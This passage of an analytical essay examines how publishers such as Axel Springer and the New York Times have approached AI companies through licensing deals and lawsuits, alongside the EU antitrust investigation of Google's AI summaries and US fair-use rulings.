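The European Commission opened a competition investigation of Google's AI summaries on 9 December 2025, twenty months after Döpfner's article. It is examining whether Google pays publishers too little or sets unfair conditions for keeping their content out of the summaries, according to *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries* (Sinico, 2025). The Commission is also concerned that Google may have put rival AI developers at a disadvantage by giving itself privileged access to content, according to *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (SCL, 2025). Fines can reach 10 percent of Google's annual worldwide revenue.

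In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution on AI and copyright (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). According to IO+, the resolution demanded immediate and proportionate payment, rejected a one-off lump sum, and asked for compensation for past use. But Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, so the resolution imposed no duty on any AI company.

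The first concrete change came in Britain, where regulators ordered Google in June 2026 to let publishers keep their content out of AI search features. On the same day, Google announced a worldwide opt-out that does not affect ordinary search rankings. The European Commission then asked publishers whether they would use it. As Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, publishers that stay in feed the summaries that replace visits to their sites, while those that opt out may disappear from the part of the page that people see first. The right to opt out therefore does not remove the dependence on Google that Döpfner admitted in 2014.

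French publishers have asked their national competition authority to make Google pay, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*.

Pressure for legislation grew in the autumn. According to Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026), the Commission held a consultation on copyright and AI until 3 November, and on 20 November Germany and 14 other member states asked it for a proposal. By 3 December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported only thirteen countries behind the German initiative. The Commission plans a package that touches on copyright for the second quarter of 2027, and negotiations with Parliament and the member states will follow.

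More than two and a half years after Döpfner promised quicker action, the EU has an open investigation but no new copyright law. The previous effort took about five years, from his letter to Schmidt to the 2019 directive. The new package could still take less time, but it would have to pass by the spring of 2029.

His explanation of why politicians would hurry has held up less well than the timetable. The Commission is investigating unfair terms, and the governments want creators to receive fair pay. Both are the kind of market questions he thought had failed to move politicians the first time. The German government also warns in its proposal that new rules could make AI models more expensive or harder to get in Europe, which gives politicians a reason to go slowly.

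## Licensing to OpenAI or going to court

Döpfner signed a contract with OpenAI, one of the companies he placed beside Google at the top of the AI market, four months before he wrote in the FAZ that Google had already won. On 13 December 2023 Axel Springer and OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give users summaries of selected articles from Politico, Business Insider, Bild and Welt. According to OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023), the summaries would cover paywalled articles too and come with attribution and links to the full texts. OpenAI would also use the publisher's content to train its models.

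Confino (2023) reported in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI agrees to pay German media giant Axel Springer* that the deal is not exclusive, so Axel Springer could license the same articles to OpenAI's competitors. Neither company published the price. In *OpenAI to pay Axel Springer SE tens of millions*, Cullen and Davalos cited a person with direct knowledge of the contract who said it ran for three years and was worth tens of millions of euros. Another source told the New York Times that it brought in more than ten million dollars a year, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The two figures are consistent, but both come from unnamed sources.

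### Döpfner's reasons

At the INMA congress in London in April 2024, a delegate asked Döpfner why he had "made a pact with the devil", and what he thought of the New York Times, which had sued OpenAI two weeks after his deal. He replied that it was "okay to do both in parallel" and that licensing and suing could both contribute to a good outcome. Ponsford (2024) gives the fullest account of his reasons in *Why Axel Springer CEO Mathias Dopfner made ‘pact with the devil’*.

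The first was speed. Döpfner said that he had fought for 15 years for the 2019 reform, and that publishers then lacked the collective bargaining power to benefit from it. This time he personally approached Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and they had a deal within two months. He thought it smarter to "establish the principle as a matter of fact through a deal" than to spend another three or five years on lawsuits and regulation.

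Timing helps to explain why Döpfner treated OpenAI differently from Google. When publishers began asking Google for money, they already depended on the readers it sent them. ChatGPT was barely a year old in December 2023, and Axel Springer could have walked away from talks with OpenAI without losing much of its audience.

Döpfner's other reason was that the deal included payment for delivering new stories, which he called its most important part. Payment for training data, he said, "might be a short-term gain". A developer that has trained a model on Welt's archive may not need to buy that archive again. But ChatGPT needs a current report to answer a question about what a minister said this morning, so the publisher has something new to sell every day. If this works, the companies whose AI Döpfner expected to take over aggregation will pay for original reporting.

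Much of the press described the deal differently. Confino's headline mentioned only training, although his article covered both uses. *Axel Springer CEO on OpenAI deal*, which reports the same London talk, also describes the money as payment for training and the summaries as an extra. CJR reported that OpenAI received the right to train and offered the summaries and links in return. The contract covers both uses, but how it divides the money between them is not public, so only Döpfner's word supports his claim about which mattered more.

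The market has since moved in the direction he described. Rob Kelly, a podcast host who once ran a magazine publisher's licensing business, has logged 99 AI licensing deals. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), he says that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and that roughly 40 to 50 percent now emphasise it. The comparison is loose, since a deal can include training without emphasising it. Kelly expects AI companies to keep buying training data, but he sees spending moving towards content used in answers.

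### Sulzberger's case for a fight

In *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news*, a June 2026 speech to a publishers' congress in Marseille, Sulzberger argued that AI companies pay for engineers, chips and electricity but take journalism without permission or compensation, first during training and then countless times every day when their products answer questions. He told his colleagues that the profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" in response.

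He does not reject licensing. His own newspaper licenses its work to Amazon for $20 million to $25 million a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Press Gazette. But he urged publishers to "deal carefully", because the AI companies have already taken the articles and intend to use them anyway, which gives them extraordinary leverage. He said a publisher should ask before signing whether the price is close to fair value and whether the publisher keeps a real say over how its work is used.

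Sulzberger's best argument against Döpfner is that the AI companies publicise their deals while telling courts and lawmakers that they owe creators nothing. In London, Döpfner had found it "very encouraging" that the companies seemed to understand that they must contribute. But OpenAI's contract with Axel Springer shows only that OpenAI considered that payment worthwhile. It does not establish a principle that would oblige OpenAI to pay other publishers when it would prefer not to.

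Litigation has been as slow as Döpfner feared. By June 2026 the New York Times had spent two and a half years and more than $20 million on its suit. A year of Amazon's payments to the paper would roughly cover that, but few newspapers have that kind of income. Roger Lynch, then chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, told the US Congress in 2024 that many media companies could go out of business before such cases ended, and he signed a deal with OpenAI that August.

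Sulzberger also doubts that licence fees can make up for lost readers. He cited a study in which competing AI models sent publishers 96 percent less traffic than Google search did. The links promised in Axel Springer's contract may therefore be worth little. Kelly thinks publishers should stop making this comparison, since a start-up with no Google traffic would be thrilled with visitors from ChatGPT. But Bild, unlike a start-up, has to pay for a newsroom that it built on far more traffic.

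### Publishers without an offer

Döpfner ended his London remarks with a warning about legal protection for intellectual property: "If we don't achieve it collectively, we will be lost." He was asking publishers to lobby together for a new law, not to set prices together. Even so, the warning is in some tension with his OpenAI deal, which he had negotiated alone. With access to Bild and Welt, OpenAI can answer many questions about German news and has less need for other German publishers.

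Some publishers have found OpenAI unwilling to license their content. Mumsnet, a British parenting forum, suggested a licence, and its founder said OpenAI replied that it was more interested in data that was not easily accessible online. DPCMO, which represents Danish publishers collectively, says OpenAI declined meaningful negotiations and then refused to take part in talks with a government-appointed mediator. The Danish publishers had stuck together, as Döpfner recommended, but did not get a contract, and DPCMO announced legal action in February 2026.

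The sums differ widely too. Press Gazette cites reports from 2024 that OpenAI was offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year. Axel Springer reportedly got more than $10 million, and News Corp, owner of the Wall Street Journal, about $50 million. Larger publishers supply more articles, so unequal payments aren't necessarily unfair. But confidential prices make it hard for a small publisher to know what to ask for, which makes Axel Springer's deal less useful to it as a precedent.

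CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) reports that the vast majority of news publishers can't afford a formal deal or a lawsuit. It also cites the media writer Kari McMahon, who argues that hasty separate deals could make it harder to agree on industry-wide licensing standards. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are in the hardest position, because big publishers have lawyers and small ones mostly want people to discover them.

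A publisher with Döpfner's influence could have used the OpenAI deal to win terms for others, such as a published price or an option for smaller titles to join. That criticism is fairer than saying Axel Springer should have refused the deal. If it had refused, OpenAI might have gone to another large publisher, and Danish newspapers would have been no better off.

Publishers have started to organise since then. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, has negotiated opt-in agreements for its members with two small AI companies. Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, describes SPUR as a coalition that wants common standards for AI licensing. More than 40 members joined in October 2026, including the news agency AFP and The Economist, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*.

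### Whether others followed

Press Gazette keeps a running list of deals and disputes between publishers and AI companies. At the end of May 2026 it had 41 entries for deals and 23 for lawsuits or other legal action. Thirty-eight of the deals came after Axel Springer's contract with OpenAI. These counts are a rough measure, since one entry covers more than 500 publications and a few concern photo agencies or websites such as Reddit. Condé Nast made a further deal, with Meta, in November 2026 (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*).

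Döpfner was right that publishers could license and sue at the same time. He was asked about two companies that had made opposite choices, but many publishers now do both. News Corp licenses to OpenAI and Meta, and CNN has a contract with Meta. Both are suing the AI search company Perplexity. The Guardian and Condé Nast have signed with OpenAI and joined a suit against Cohere, a Canadian AI company.

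Axel Springer belongs to this group too. Its American titles Politico and Business Insider are plaintiffs in the Cohere case, which began in February 2025. Axel Springer's other deals include one with Microsoft for the news summaries in its Copilot assistant and one with the start-up ProRata, which promised to share half its subscription revenue with publishers. As far as Kelly knows, ProRata has not yet paid its publishers anything. Meta approached Axel Springer about a licence in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by CJR, but Press Gazette's list included no such deal at the end of May 2026.

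Axel Springer's deal did not necessarily cause the ones that followed. OpenAI had agreed five months earlier to pay the Associated Press for its archive, but paying for current articles in ChatGPT's answers was apparently new. After the New York Times sued, AI companies also had reason to pay publishers to avoid further lawsuits. News Corp signed its five-year, $250 million contract a few months later, and nobody can say how much of the price was due to Döpfner's example and how much to the threat of litigation.

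Two gaps in the list count against a general principle that AI companies should pay publishers. The list shows no new OpenAI deal with a news publisher for more than a year after the Washington Post deal in April 2025, while Meta, Amazon and Microsoft kept signing them. Google began paying publishers in an AI programme in December 2025, but Press Gazette notes that these are not licensing deals, and a company that pays for a "partnership" can keep denying that it needs permission.

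### What the American courts have decided

Whether AI companies need permission to copy protected works in the United States depends largely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without it. *Publishers versus AI* (Tobitt, 2025) summarises the early rulings. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that training Anthropic's model Claude on books was fair use, but that the company had infringed copyright by building a central library of them. Another judge ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that plaintiffs with better evidence of harm to their market would often win. Newspapers can probably supply such evidence more easily than novelists, because AI answers about the day's news compete directly with their articles.

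Thomson Reuters had already won against a competitor that used its legal summaries to train a search tool. As Tobitt reports, the judge ruled in February 2025 that this was not fair use, because it was commercial and served no further purpose.

In November 2025, a New York judge refused to dismiss the publishers' claim against Cohere, because they had shown some outputs nearly identical to their articles. She also said that Cohere was entitled to republish the underlying facts. That second point favours licensing, because a court may let an AI company summarise a Politico story in new words without paying, whereas Axel Springer's contract with OpenAI covers summaries.

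The New York Times case, which the court has combined with many others, is still the most important for news publishers. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. By early November 2026, both sides were waiting for the judge to rule on fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The US government has sided with OpenAI, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*).

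The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It thinks training is probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not. If the judge agreed, AI companies could train for free but would have to pay for much of what Döpfner called the most important part of his deal. If OpenAI won broadly, payment would remain voluntary.

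The licensing deals could affect such cases. In the Thomson Reuters dispute, the News/Media Alliance argued that unlicensed copying would destroy a rapidly growing market in which publishers sell content to AI developers. Contracts like Axel Springer's help show that this market exists. OpenAI can reply that a company may buy a licence for reliable access, or to avoid a dispute, without conceding that the law requires one. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, report that material unsealed in the New York Times case could in turn strengthen publishers in licensing talks.

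Kelly expects OpenAI to settle with the New York Times before going public. A settlement might bring the newspaper a lot of money, but other publishers would still have no ruling that AI companies have to pay them.

### The end of the contract

If the three years began with the announcement, Axel Springer's contract with OpenAI expires in mid-December 2026. It is unclear whether the companies have renewed it. OpenAI still renews some deals. On 3 December 2026, the British magazine publisher Future (2026) announced that it had extended its deal with OpenAI, which it had described two years earlier as "not financially material".

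A renewal would test Döpfner's argument better than the original deal did. In 2023 OpenAI was buying several things, including training material and the goodwill of a large publisher while others threatened to sue. OpenAI has now had three years to train on Axel Springer's archive. If it pays as much again, new stories are probably worth what Döpfner said they were. A much lower price would suggest that he had mostly sold training data. Outsiders could draw either conclusion only if someone disclosed the price.
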